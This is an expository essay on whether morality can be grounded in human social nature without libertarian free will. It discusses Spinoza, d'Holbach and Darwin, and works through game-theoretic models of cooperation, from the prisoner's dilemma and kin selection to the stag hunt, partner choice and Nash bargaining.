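# Grounding Morality in Human Social Nature Without Libertarian Free Will

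## The question and the kinds of moral claim at stake

People live by moral norms, shared standards of conduct whose breach others resent or penalise. Many philosophers and scientists trace these norms to the needs and feelings of a social animal that survives by cooperating, and they see no need for a divine lawgiver or a will outside the chain of causes. The approach is older than the theory of evolution. It leaves open whether this origin can justify a norm as well as explain it, and whether anyone can have an obligation, or deserve anything, if nobody could ever have acted differently.

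In a simple example, Piet and Lena agree to hunt a deer that neither could bring down alone. Piet promises to hold the lower end of the valley while Lena drives the animal towards him. Around noon he spots a hare, goes after it and catches it, and the deer escapes through the gap he has left. Piet eats that night, but Lena and her children do not. Nobody forced him to leave, he understood the plan, and he knew how much the deer mattered to her.

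Lena has several complaints open to her, and in anger people tend to run them together.

| Kind of claim | What Lena might say | Control it seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "It was bad that my children went hungry." | None |
| Deontic | "Piet ought to have stayed. Leaving was wrong." | Piet was able to stay |
| Character | "Piet is greedy and unreliable." | The act came from his own concerns, whether or not he chose to have them |
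| Desert | "Piet deserves to suffer for it." | The act was up to him in a way that makes his suffering fair even if it does no good |

Small changes to the story can make some of these claims true and others false. If a storm had scattered the deer, the children's hunger would have been just as bad, but nobody would have done wrong. If Piet had broken his leg on the way down the valley, Lena could not say that he ought to have been at his post, because most people think that nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. Philosophers call this principle "ought" implies "can". *Obligation and Responsibility* (Pereboom 2024), a review of Ishtiyaque Haji's book of the same name, gives a modern example: if you promise to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down five miles short, you no longer have the obligation, though you still know how to drive. The principle has critics, and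 even its supporters disagree about what "can" means. On the reading that *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* (Elzein 2020) takes from Haji, a severe enough phobia of water makes a person unable to save a drowning child, even if she would succeed once she went in. It is less clear whether a strong enough appetite for hare could ever have the same effect.

Claims about character require less than claims about desert. Piet may have learned his greed in a famine before he was six, but he is still greedy. Some philosophers say an act is attributable to a person when it reflects who he is, which can be true even if he deserves nothing for it.

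Desert needs the most, at least in the form at the centre of the free will debate. Basic desert means deserving blame or praise just for having acted as one did, apart from any good the blame or praise may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) offers a test for whether one believes in it. In the test, an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter or reform anybody. Anyone who thinks that Piet should still fare slightly worse than Lena, on account of the deer, believes in basic desert. Lena and the neighbours can respond to Piet without relying on basic desert. She may refuse to hunt with him next month, or they may make him hand over some meat so that he keeps his next promise.

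Even the "none" in the evaluative row can be disputed. Elzein reports that Haji, who thinks determinism would abolish obligation, allows that talk of good and bad may survive it. Haji went further in a 2012 book, tying intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake, to the availability of alternatives. In *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, a review of that book, Pereboom disagrees. He says a gift to Oxfam that feeds hungry people really would make them better off, and he takes this benefit to be a reason for giving that does not depend on any obligation to give. Lena's children are a similar case.

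### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including every choice. If it is true, the laws and the state of the world a century before Piet's birth already settled that he would go after the hare. The idea is ancient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003), though nobody treated it mathematically until the eighteenth century.

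Libertarian free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the power to choose otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If Piet had this power and the day were rewound to noon, with the same hare, hunger and thoughts, he might stay where he was instead.

Determinism rules out that power by definition, but philosophers disagree about how much else is lost with it. In the classification given in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (Morris 2023), incompatibilists think free will is impossible if determinism is true. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, so they reject determinism. Hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that no one has free will. The label goes back to William James's 1884 address *The dilemma of determinism*, which contrasted an old-fashioned, "hard" determinism that "did not shrink from such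 words as fatality" with a "soft" determinism whose defenders called it freedom. James dismissed the soft kind as "a quagmire of evasion".

Soft determinism has fared rather well since, and its modern form is compatibilism, the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. A typical compatibilist asks whether Piet acted on his own wishes, whether he could understand reasons for staying, and whether anyone coerced him. Compatibilists do not have to believe in determinism. They think that its truth would not by itself rule out free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns that many recent writers use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility alone. Someone can accept that claim without accepting the one about free will. John Martin Fischer's "semicompatibilism", for example, allows that determinism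 may remove the ability to do otherwise but holds that people can be morally responsible anyway.

That leaves free will scepticism, the view that we lack the free will that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true. Suppose determinism is false, and an uncaused flicker in Piet's brain at noon tipped him towards the hare. Sceptics argue that this gives him no more control than he would have under determinism, since nothing about Piet settled which way the flicker went. Pereboom, who calls his own version hard incompatibilism, argues along these lines against the main libertarian theories. He finds this objection weakest against the theory that the person himself, rather than any event in him, starts the action, but he rejects that theory because he cannot reconcile it with physics.

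Giving up libertarian free will does not make a person a hard determinist. She may be a compatibilist, or a sceptic about free will who takes no position on determinism. Most present-day sceptics take no position, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics has put universal determinism in doubt. Ted Honderich, one of the few who still defend determinism, replies that everyday choices would be no less caused if particles behaved by chance. Few philosophers are hard determinists. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 59 per cent of those who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent towards libertarianism and 11 per cent towards "no free will", an option that covers both sceptics and hard determinists.

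### What "grounded in social nature" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and arguments for one of them often pass as arguments for another.

It can mean that social nature caused moral belief. On this reading, Lena resents Piet because she descends from, and grew up among, people who were interdependent (each did better when particular others did well) and so learned to mind desertion. The biologist E. O. Wilson had this kind of explanation in mind in 1975 when he proposed that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* replies that moral philosophers mostly want to know which moral claims are justified, not to explain behaviour. An evolved tendency to favour kin may well have produced the conviction that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers, but a person who learns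 this can still wonder whether we do owe them more. The causal story may also be incomplete. People may believe that pointless suffering is bad partly because they have noticed that it is.

Grounding morality in human social nature can also mean that facts about social life make moral claims true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both seem to report facts, and we know what would make the claim about Nyx true. The claim about Nigel might be true because people who depend on each other need to be able to rely on promises. Neo-Aristotelians look to what human beings need to flourish, and constructivists to commitments that people already have, worked out from a privileged standpoint such as that of an impartial spectator. Other realists object that facts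 that depend on us in this way are not the moral facts we were asking about.

It can also mean that social nature gives people reason to comply. Piet is the best tracker in the valley and is moving away tomorrow. He might grant that leaving was wrong, and even that it was wrong because hunters need to trust one another, and still ask why that should matter to him. Some philosophers think he cannot sincerely judge his act wrong and feel no pull against it. Others reply that a depressed, weak-willed or wicked person can. Several of them add that the judgement, or its truth, still gives such a person a reason, which they are failing to act on.

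Strictly, to ground morality is to give the facts that make moral claims true or norms justified. A history of how people came to hold those claims explains their beliefs, but it does not ground the claims without further argument.

### What "objective" can mean

A claim is objective in the main sense if it is stance-independent, meaning that it is true whatever any person or group believes or feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which would still be made of carbon if everybody thought otherwise, but whose value of a thousand dollars would change if enough people changed their minds. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, says more exactly that a fact is stance-independent if one can fully describe what it consists in without mentioning anybody's attitudes, actual or hypothetical.

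A stance-independent fact can still depend on minds. Hunger exists only in creatures with minds, yet whether Lena's children are hungry does not depend on what Piet, or the whole valley, thinks about it. A morality built on the needs of social animals could therefore be entirely about minds and still have stance-independent parts.

People also call a claim objective when they mean that it holds for all humans alike, which is different from being stance-independent. Someone could believe that different castes have different duties as a fact about the universe. Those duties would be stance-independent but not the same for everyone. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) develops a view with the reverse combination, on which moral judgements owe their truth to people's attitudes and are objective if they hold from every standpoint.

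Researchers have tried to find out which sort of objectivity ordinary people believe in, usually by describing a disagreement and asking whether at least one side must be mistaken. Hopster cites a 2013 study in which participants said yes in 60 to 85 per cent of cases about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, but in only 15 per cent of cases about first-trimester abortion, though a majority also classed abortion as a moral issue. The question is a poor test of belief in stance-independence, because someone can think there is a single right answer and still think that human attitudes make it right.

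Finally, "objective" can mean binding on people whatever they want. Hopster speaks of the inescapable authority that moral judgements seem to have. Stance-independence does not provide this authority, since the fact that a diamond is carbon is stance-independent but does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. The authority does not obviously require stance-independence either. Legislators make up tax laws, which differ between countries, yet these laws apply even to people who would rather not pay. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether morality binds Piet more strongly than a tax law does, and what would make it do so.

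### Two challenges

One challenge to the deontic and desert claims comes from determinism. If the past and the laws fixed Piet's choice, then in some sense he could not have stayed. If "ought" implies "can" in that same sense, it was never true that he ought to have stayed, and Lena's second complaint fails just as it would if he had broken his leg. The threat to desert seems greater still, since his leaving traces back to conditions that were in place before he existed. Morris finds that free will sceptics almost all think we must give up basic desert, but agree much less about "ought". Among earlier philosophers, C. A. Campbell thought that without free will we must give up "the reality of the moral life". Many sceptics, including Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, still call acts right and wrong. Haji has argued hardest that determinism undermines obligation, and Pereboom, whose own view this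 argument threatens, calls Haji's work "the most formidable challenge to morality based on determinism available".

The other challenge comes from evolution and targets objectivity. If natural selection shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors to cooperate, then it would have given us much the same beliefs whether or not they were true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It rests on the idea that a belief loses its support once we learn that its cause had no connection with its truth. The best-known version, Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma", is an argument against moral truths that are independent of our attitudes. It applies to every row of the table, including the judgement that it was bad for the children to go hungry, which determinism did not seem to threaten.

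Answering one challenge does not necessarily help with the other. A libertarian who showed that determinism is false would still have to explain how evolved creatures came to know stance-independent moral truths. Likewise, a constructivist who accepted that moral truth depends on human attitudes would still have to say whether Piet could have stayed in the valley.

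## Determinists who based ethics on human sociability: Spinoza, Holbach and Darwin

Baruch Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), Baron d'Holbach, in *The System of Nature* (1770), and Charles Darwin, in *Every action whatever is the effect of a motive*, a private note of 1838, were all determinists who denied that people have free will. They still thought that people have good reason to treat one another well, because humans are social animals and cannot live well alone. Spinoza and d'Holbach based this reason on each person's interest in his own life and happiness, whereas Darwin came to think that people inherit a concern for others.

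### Spinoza on self-interest and other people

Spinoza complained that earlier writers on human conduct treated man as "a kingdom within a kingdom", exempt from the laws that govern everything else. He proposed to study human actions as a geometer studies lines and solids. An infant believes it freely wants milk, and a drunk believes he freely says things he will regret when sober. Spinoza thought we are all in much the same position, because we are conscious of our actions but ignorant of their causes. Each decision has a cause, which has a cause of its own, and so on without end. He also thought that everything follows necessarily from the nature of God, a name he also gave to nature as a whole, so nothing could have been otherwise. This view is stronger than determinism, which leaves open that the world might have started out differently.

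Spinoza says the notions of praise and blame, sin and merit grew out of people's belief that they are free.

Spinoza kept the words "good" and "bad" but redefined them. He called good what we certainly know to be useful to us, so the same music can be good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither for someone who is deaf. He thought that reason requires each of us to seek what is really useful to him. He knew that many of his readers thought this principle impious, but he argued that it leads to justice. Nobody can do without things outside himself, and the most useful of these are the ones whose nature agrees with his own. Two people of the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone, so nothing is more useful to a human being than another human being. But people agree in nature only insofar as they live by reason. Their passions set them against each other,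 as when Paul loves something that Peter has and only one of them can have it. Reasonable people want most of all to understand, and one person's understanding leaves no less for anybody else. Each therefore wants for others the good he wants for himself, and wants them to be reasonable too, since reasonable people are the most useful to live among. Spinoza concludes that such people are just, faithful and honourable.

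Spinoza thinks people rarely live by reason. Most are "envious and troublesome one to another", though they can hardly bear to live alone and get far more convenience than injury from society. Knowing what is good for us does not help much by itself, because only a stronger emotion can overcome an emotion, and desire for something in front of us easily overcomes desire for a future good. This happened to Piet, who understood the plan but went after the hare. Societies therefore have to restrain people with threats. Spinoza thinks that "just", "unjust" and "sin" have meaning only within a state that has laws, and that sin is simply disobedience to the state. A citizen can still call a law bad because it causes discord, but it is hard to see how he could call it unjust.

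Spinoza's argument also works better for goods like understanding, which people can share without dividing, than for goods like a deer. An argument from usefulness gives a person little reason to care about anyone who has nothing to offer him. Spinoza himself draws this conclusion about animals. He grants that they feel, but says that we may use them as we please because their nature is unlike ours.

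Spinoza's friend Henry Oldenburg asked in *Letter 77* how anyone could be blamed for an act he could not have avoided. Spinoza answered in *Letter 78* that people may be excusable and suffer all the same. A horse is excusable for being a horse, but it still has to live as one. A man who goes mad from a dog's bite is excusable too, "yet he is rightly suffocated". Oldenburg replied that such a killing would be cruel if it did not protect others. Spinoza could have agreed, since he never claimed that the madman deserved it, and on this view only the protection of others justifies the harm.

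Spinoza's remarks on the emotions show the same attitude. A ruler who punishes to keep the peace acts from duty and should feel no indignation, because indignation is a form of hatred and hatred is always bad. Someone living by reason tries to answer hatred with kindness. Even repentance is no virtue, because the person who repents has given way first to a bad desire and then to pain. But few people live by reason, and among the rest Spinoza allows that repentance does more good than harm. He could accept Lena's complaints that her children's hunger was bad for them and that Piet was weak. He could even say that reason required Piet to stay, if this means that staying was what Piet really needed to do. But he would reject the claim that Piet deserves to suffer.

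### D'Holbach on whether fatalism is dangerous

The German-born Parisian philosopher d'Holbach devoted a whole chapter to the worry that Spinoza had answered in a few lines to Oldenburg. D'Holbach thought humans were purely physical, and he described a person's life as a line that nature commands him to trace without ever swerving from it. He called this view fatalism, but he did not mean that effort is useless. A man who knows that fire burns by its nature still does his best to put it out, and his effort is one of the causes that determine how far it spreads.

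D'Holbach's critics said that if all actions are necessary, nobody has merit and nobody has the right to punish, or even to be angry. He replied that to impute an act to someone is only to name him as its author. Merit and demerit depend on how the act affects other people, and necessity does not change those effects, just as a stone that falls on your arm hurts just as much even though it has no will. He compared a judge who sentences a criminal to an architect who fits gutters to a house, or a farmer who builds a bank against a river.

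An objector could say that courts do not treat people like rivers, since they punish intentional harm and excuse accidents. D'Holbach answers that the law targets the will because fear, education and public opinion can change it. A person whom none of these can influence is like a madman, whom society may confine without supposing that he chose his madness.

Comparing punishment to controlling a river would allow any punishment that worked, because nobody owes a river anything. D'Holbach nevertheless puts strict limits on the right to punish. He says society loses that right over people to whom it gave no education and no means of earning a living, and that punishing them is like building a hovel and then blaming the tenant for its discomforts. He is especially angry about laws that put starving people to death for theft, and he adds that executions do not even deter, since thieves commit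 robberies at the foot of the scaffold. His point about deterrence follows from treating punishment as flood control, but his point about the hovel concerns fairness and needs a further principle about what a society owes its members. D'Holbach finds that principle in utility, holding that a society is just when it secures the needs, protection and liberty of all its members. He also admits that an unjust society is as much the product of necessity as the criminals it punishes. So when he calls a society unjust, he can only mean that it does its members harm they have reason to resent, not that it could have done better.

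D'Holbach argues that we should be virtuous because sociable creatures need virtue to be happy. We depend on other people's goodwill, and remorse is the pain of expecting to lose it. He imagines a villain who escapes detection all his life and admits on his deathbed that he would rather have lived in peace on bread and water. The example is invented, and d'Holbach undermines it himself. He says in one place that no wicked man is free of shame, and in another that thieves and assassins who live only among themselves feel neither shame nor remorse. If the second claim is right, his argument shows only that everyone needs the goodwill of some group, which could be a gang. Piet could move to a valley where nobody knows him and have the goodwill of his new neighbours.

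D'Holbach replaced desert with humility and indulgence. In his view, someone who believes in necessity cannot be proud of his talents, since he received everything he has, and will see a wicked man as a tree that grew crooked in poor soil. D'Holbach thought this general tolerance would be the greatest benefit of his doctrine.

### Darwin's note on free will

Darwin wrote his note on 6 September 1838, when he was 29, more than twenty years before *On the Origin of Species*. He argues that every action results from a motive, and that motives come from heredity, education, the influence of others and circumstance. A man may want to jump off a bridge to save somebody and not dare. He could jump, but other motives prevent him. We can see that strong, constant passions determine what we do, but when passions are weak and conflict, we call the result free will. Like Spinoza, Darwin explains the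 "general delusion" about free will by ignorance of causes. People can plainly act, but they can seldom analyse their motives, which were originally mostly instinctive, so they suppose that there are none.

Darwin thought this view should teach humility, because "one deserves no credit for anything", and that nobody ought to blame others. We loathe wickedness as we loathe a diseased body, but he thought pity more fitting, since necessary wickedness is no stranger than necessary illness. It is right to punish criminals, "but solely to deter others". Present-day theories of deterrence and quarantine develop this position more carefully. Darwin added that anyone who believes all this will pay great attention to education. He also saw that the view conflicts with the idea of an afterlife in which sins are punished.

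Darwin thought belief in determinism would not be dangerous, because only someone who had thought a great deal could be fully convinced of it, and such a person would know that his happiness lay in doing good. The first point is not very reassuring, because people can act on a doctrine they only half believe. The second is a brief version of d'Holbach's argument.

Darwin never published the note as part of his moral theory. His chapter on conscience in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874) does not discuss free will, and in it he even writes that someone who has to overcome fear before doing good "deserves" in one way more credit than someone to whom it comes easily. In a letter of 1880, reproduced in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*, he says that a man who jumps into a river to save a life without a second's thought is "deservedly more honoured" than one who calculates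 first. He may have changed his mind since 1838, or he may have been using everyday moral language, as determinists do. Either way, anyone who credits him with a determinist ethics has to combine texts written more than thirty years apart.

### Conscience in *The Descent of Man*

According to Hale (2021) in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, Darwin took up the subject to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently but declared publicly in 1869 that it could not account for the human mind or morality. Darwin also wanted to show that moral feeling did not grow out of self-interest, which he called a "low motive".

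Darwin's central claim is that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He argues for this in four steps.

Darwin observes that many animals enjoy one another's company, warn one another of danger and sometimes take risks for one another. His evidence is largely anecdotal. He describes an old male baboon that came back down a hillside to rescue a young one from a pack of dogs, and a blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah that was so fat he concluded its companions had been feeding it. He also reports that herds drive out or gore their wounded members, which he calls "almost the blackest fact in natural history". He thinks the social instincts probably began as an extension of the affection between parents and young, and that natural selection then strengthened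 them. Among animals that gained from living close together, he argues, those that cared least for company died in greater numbers, and communities with the most sympathetic members reared the most offspring. This sympathy extends only to an animal's own community, not to its whole species.

Darwin's argument depends most on the step about memory, which has to explain why a person feels that he *ought* to have followed one impulse when he in fact followed another. Darwin says that hunger, lust and vengeance are often stronger than the social instincts, but that the social instincts last. Hunger fades once we have eaten, and we can hardly call it back to mind, but we go on caring about our companions and what they think of us.

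Piet fits Darwin's account of conscience closely. At noon he wants the hare more than he cares about Lena. By evening he is full and only faintly remembers his hunger, but he still cares about her and her children. He cannot help comparing the two, and he feels the dissatisfaction that any animal feels when a lasting instinct goes unsatisfied. Darwin calls this remorse or regret, or shame when it chiefly concerns the judgement of others. Piet then resolves to act differently next time, and so conscience "looks backwards, and serves as a guide for the future". Darwin's own example is a swallow that abandons her late nestlings when the urge to migrate overtakes her. If she had our memory, he says, she would arrive in the south in agony, unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger.

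Darwin's cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood thought conscience was essentially shame at other people's disapproval. Darwin replied with the example of a pointer, a dog bred to stand still and show where game is. A good pointer tempted into rushing at a hare would afterwards be dissatisfied with itself. Disapproval matters a great deal in Darwin's theory, but he thought an animal that acted against its own lasting impulses could feel regret without it.

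Darwin argued that once people could talk, a community could express its wishes, and common opinion about how each member should act for the public good became the main guide to conduct. Public opinion has this power because sympathy makes us care what others think. It can also go badly wrong. Darwin mentions men who suffered agonies of shame for refusing a duel, and Hindus who probably felt more remorse over eating unclean food than they would have over a theft. John Morley, who reviewed *The Descent of Man*, told Darwin that he relied too much on natural selection here. Morley wrote that communities choose which qualities to admire through their laws and customs, and pass them on "in the air" rather than from father to son.

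Darwin thought that practice strengthens sympathy and self-command until a hungry man no longer thinks of stealing. He suspected that children could inherit such habits, though he had some doubt, because senseless customs ought then to be heritable too. Biologists have since abandoned the idea, but the rest of his theory does not depend on it.

The theory explains remorse well where the forbidden desire is brief, but some desires last. Darwin concedes in a footnote that hatred may be the most persistent feeling of all, and that people with an early form of conscience would probably have felt guilty for failing to take revenge. He repeats a case from a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man on the magistrate's farm believed that he owed it to his dead wife to kill a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life, and for months the man could not rest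 or eat. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in excellent health, having killed a woman, according to his other wife. Darwin accepts that the man had felt remorse. This is a single colonial anecdote, but if Darwin is right about it, a person can feel remorse for doing what Darwin himself would call right.

His account of "ought" has the same limit. The word seems "merely to imply the consciousness of the existence of a rule of conduct", wherever the rule came from. In this sense we can say that a pointer ought to point, and people once said that an insulted gentleman ought to fight. This meaning is compatible with determinism, since Lena can tell Piet that he ought to have stayed as long as there is a rule about keeping one's post, whether or not he could have kept it. But it also makes the claim that the gentleman ought to fight as justified as hers.

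Claims about character hold up better, because they do not require that a person chose his character. A man who lacks sympathy, and whose bad desires remain as strong in memory as they were at the time, is "essentially a bad man", and only fear of punishment and concern for his own long-term interests can restrain him.

### Darwin's standard of the general good

Darwin did want to say that some rules are better than others. He proposed the general good, rather than the general happiness, as the standard of morality. By the general good he meant that as many individuals as possible grow up strong, healthy and with their faculties unimpaired, given the circumstances they live in. His reason was that human and animal social instincts developed by nearly the same steps and for the good of the community, so it would be "advisable" to use one definition for both. This gives biologists a reason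 to keep their terms consistent, but it does not explain why Piet should care about the general good, or why anyone should prefer vigour to happiness when the two conflict. Darwin himself brings happiness back a little later as an important secondary guide.

Darwin's moral judgements go well beyond the instincts he describes. He calls slavery a great crime, though until recently even the most civilised nations had not thought it one. He says that as tribes unite into nations, each person can see by simple reason that he should extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met, and that only an artificial barrier then keeps him from extending them to people of all nations. Yet on his account sympathy first evolved for the community alone, and social animals reared like hive-bees would have a conscience very unlike ours. The wider standard has to come from reason, and Darwin does not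 explain what makes reason's conclusions correct. He doubted that the social instincts alone would ever have led anyone to love his enemies, and thought that this had also required reason, instruction and "the love or fear of God".

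## How cooperation can evolve and why it needs norms

Darwin thought that communities with the most sympathetic members would rear the most offspring. But he saw that a man who fights bravely for his tribe also protects its cowards, who are more likely to survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, quote his admission that a high standard of morality gives "slight or no advantage to each individual man and his children" over the rest of the tribe. Darwin had no mathematics for working out when the advantage to the tribe would outweigh the disadvantage to the individual, but biologists and economists have since supplied some, mostly from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

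### Free riders, relatives and reputations

Suppose a hunter with plenty of meat can give some to a hungry neighbour. Giving lowers his fitness, roughly the number of offspring he can expect to leave, by *c* and raises the neighbour's by a larger amount, *b*. Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 3. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from the four possible outcomes when two people can each help the other in this way. If both help, each gains *b* − *c*, which is 2. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, he loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the other person does, refusing leaves you 1 better off than helping, although both do better if both help than if neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call someone who accepts help without giving any a free rider.

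Suppose six people always help, five never do, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. Five of the ten people a helper meets are helpers, so she averages 3 × 5/10 − 1 = 0.5 per meeting. A free rider meets six helpers and averages 1.8. Free riders therefore leave more offspring, the next generation has fewer helpers, and eventually there are none. Average fitness is 2 when everybody helps and 0 when nobody does, so natural selection has made the population worse off. Helping can survive only if something directs its benefits towards other helpers.

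Family ties can do this. Under a rule the biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines *r* as the probability that a gene copy taken from the helper is identical by descent to the one at the same place in the recipient. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. In the example, helping a sibling is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, more than the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. Helping a cousin is worth only 0.375, so it does not. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which he would break even.

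Kinship can support very large societies where one mother has enormous numbers of young, as in ants and termites. Richerson and his co-authors point out that most animals have few close relatives, so most animal societies are small. Humans, however, cooperate with people who are not family.

Unrelated people can still gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Suppose helping costs the helper *c* = 1 unit and gives the other person *b* = 3, and let *w* be the probability after each meeting that the two will meet again. In a simple strategy called tit-for-tat, a person helps the first time and then does whatever the other person did last time. Two people who follow it each gain 2 units per meeting and can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. A free rider who meets such a person gains 3 units once and nothing afterwards. If *w* is 1/2, two reciprocators each expect 4 units over two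 meetings, which is more than the free rider gains. If *w* is 1/4, they each expect only 2.67 units, which is less. In general, reciprocating is better than free riding when *w* > *c*/*b*, which is 1/3 here.

Strict tit-for-tat works badly when accidents happen. If Piet misses one turn because he is ill, Lena refuses next time, Piet then refuses in return, and the quarrel can go on for as long as they know each other. A more generous version recovers from such mistakes by forgiving a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two times in three here. Selection can therefore favour some forgiveness even among creatures for whom forgiving has no benefit in itself.

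People can also refuse a free rider they have never met if they have heard about him. Let *q* be the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, and suppose that helpers help everyone except known free riders. A free rider then gains 3 from each helper who has not heard of him and nothing from the others, an average of 3 × (1 − *q*) per helper he meets. A helper who meets a helper gains 2, so helping does better than free riding if *q* > *c*/*b*, which is again one in three. If half the valley knows about Piet, he averages 1.5 per helper he meets, when he could gain 2 by helping. Reputation probably works so well for humans because they can talk, and much of their talk is about other people.

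### The stag hunt and shared expectations

None of this guarantees that cooperation will start. In a valley of free riders, someone who offers help first loses 1 each time, while a free rider loses nothing. According to the abstract of *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, reciprocity between pairs is stable once it is common, but it can spread while rare only if the population has at least a modest degree of relatedness.

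Repeated dealings turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which mutual help and mutual refusal are both stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, found that reputation has the same payoffs as repeated dealings and can change the game in the same way.

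In the simplest version, Piet and Lena can each catch a hare alone, but they must hunt together to catch a deer. The table shows how much meat Piet gets, and Lena's position is the same as his.

| | Lena hunts the deer | Lena hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Piet hunts the deer | 4 | 0 |
| Piet hunts hares | 3 | 3 |

Hunting hares always brings Piet 3. If *p* is the probability that Lena will do her part, hunting the deer brings him 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 3/4. If he thinks *p* is 0.7, he expects 2.8 from the deer and should hunt hares. If he thinks *p* is 0.8, he expects 3.2 and should hunt the deer.

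Lena is making the same calculation about Piet, so what each does depends on what each thinks the other expects. Two valleys with the same deer, the same hares and equally sensible hunters could settle into different habits, one hunting together and the other apart. The hunters in the second valley would be poorer, but none of them could do better by changing alone. A norm that hunters keep their posts can move a valley from hunting apart to hunting together, because it lets everybody guess correctly what the rest will do. A promise can do the same between two people. Piet's promise did not change the payoffs in the table, but it could raise Lena's estimate of *p* above three quarters.

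The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If hunting hares yielded only 2, hunting the deer would be the better choice at any probability above one half, so people with worse alternatives need less assurance before they cooperate.

These payoffs do not explain why Piet left. If he was confident that Lena was driving the deer towards him, he gave up a payoff of 4 for one of 3. He may have doubted her, or he may have given too much weight to the hare in front of him, as Spinoza and Darwin would both have suspected. A norm can help in the second case too if, when tempted, a hunter fears the consequences of leaving his post.

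### Partner choice and fair shares

Lena can also find another partner. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, distinguish partner control, in which people can't change partners and can only answer cheating with cheating, from partner choice, in which they can leave. For example, a small reef fish eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. It sometimes cheats by eating a client's mucus, and the client then swims away to another cleaner. The client only needs better service and has no need to make the cheat suffer, though losing clients still harms the cheat.

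Baumard and colleagues collect evidence that hunter-gatherers do something similar. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people who quarrel move to another camp. An anthropologist who lived among the Chenchu of India found that a man could usually join two or three other groups, but that a man with a bad enough reputation might find no group willing to keep him for long. This partly answers the worry about d'Holbach's ethics that Piet could always leave for a valley where nobody knows him, since he can do that only a few times where there are few valleys and news travels.

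People also seem to look for fairness when they choose partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let players choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they had shared. When two partners were equally fair, players usually chose the richer one. They tended to choose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change.

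Partner choice can explain what counts as a fair share, which repeated dealings alone cannot. If two people have nobody else to work with, almost any deal is better for each than none, so a very lopsided deal can last indefinitely. Once both can work with others, neither will accept less than they could get elsewhere.

Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, tested this in a computer simulation of 500 individuals, some of whom could produce 1 unit of food per period and others 2. When two of them met, one proposed a division and the other accepted it or went to look for someone else. Both the offers and the lowest acceptable share could mutate and pass to offspring, and at the start everyone offered nothing and accepted anything. After thousands of generations, when new partners were easy to find, equal producers split their food equally, while a weak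 producer paired with a strong one got 1 of the 3 units they made together. The strong producer would not accept less than 2 because he could get that by pairing with another strong one and splitting 4 units, and the weak producer could likewise get 1 with another weak one.

In a simulation by Debove and colleagues, whoever proposed the division kept nearly everything when partners were hard to find, regardless of what each had contributed. They acknowledge that real life differs from the simulation, in which everyone automatically knew everyone's reputation and nobody belonged to a camp or a family.

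André and his colleagues have since extended the theory from sharing food to most of morality. They argue that evolved moral judgement works out the terms people would have agreed on if they had bargained. On their account, these terms follow the Nash bargaining solution, which Le Pargneux (2025) describes in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* as the division that gives the largest product of the sides' gains, with each gain measured against what that side would have had without an agreement.

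Suppose Piet and Lena have 12 portions of deer to divide, and that without each other Piet would have got 4 and Lena 2. If Piet takes 7 and Lena 5, each gains 3, and the product of their gains is 9. An equal split gives a product of 8, as does a split of 8 and 4. The solution is 7 and 5 because it gives the highest product. André's team use a generalised form, in which one side's gain can weigh more than the other's. In *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, André (2022) derives this form from a two-player model in which individuals balance what they can get now against what a reputation for cooperating will bring later.

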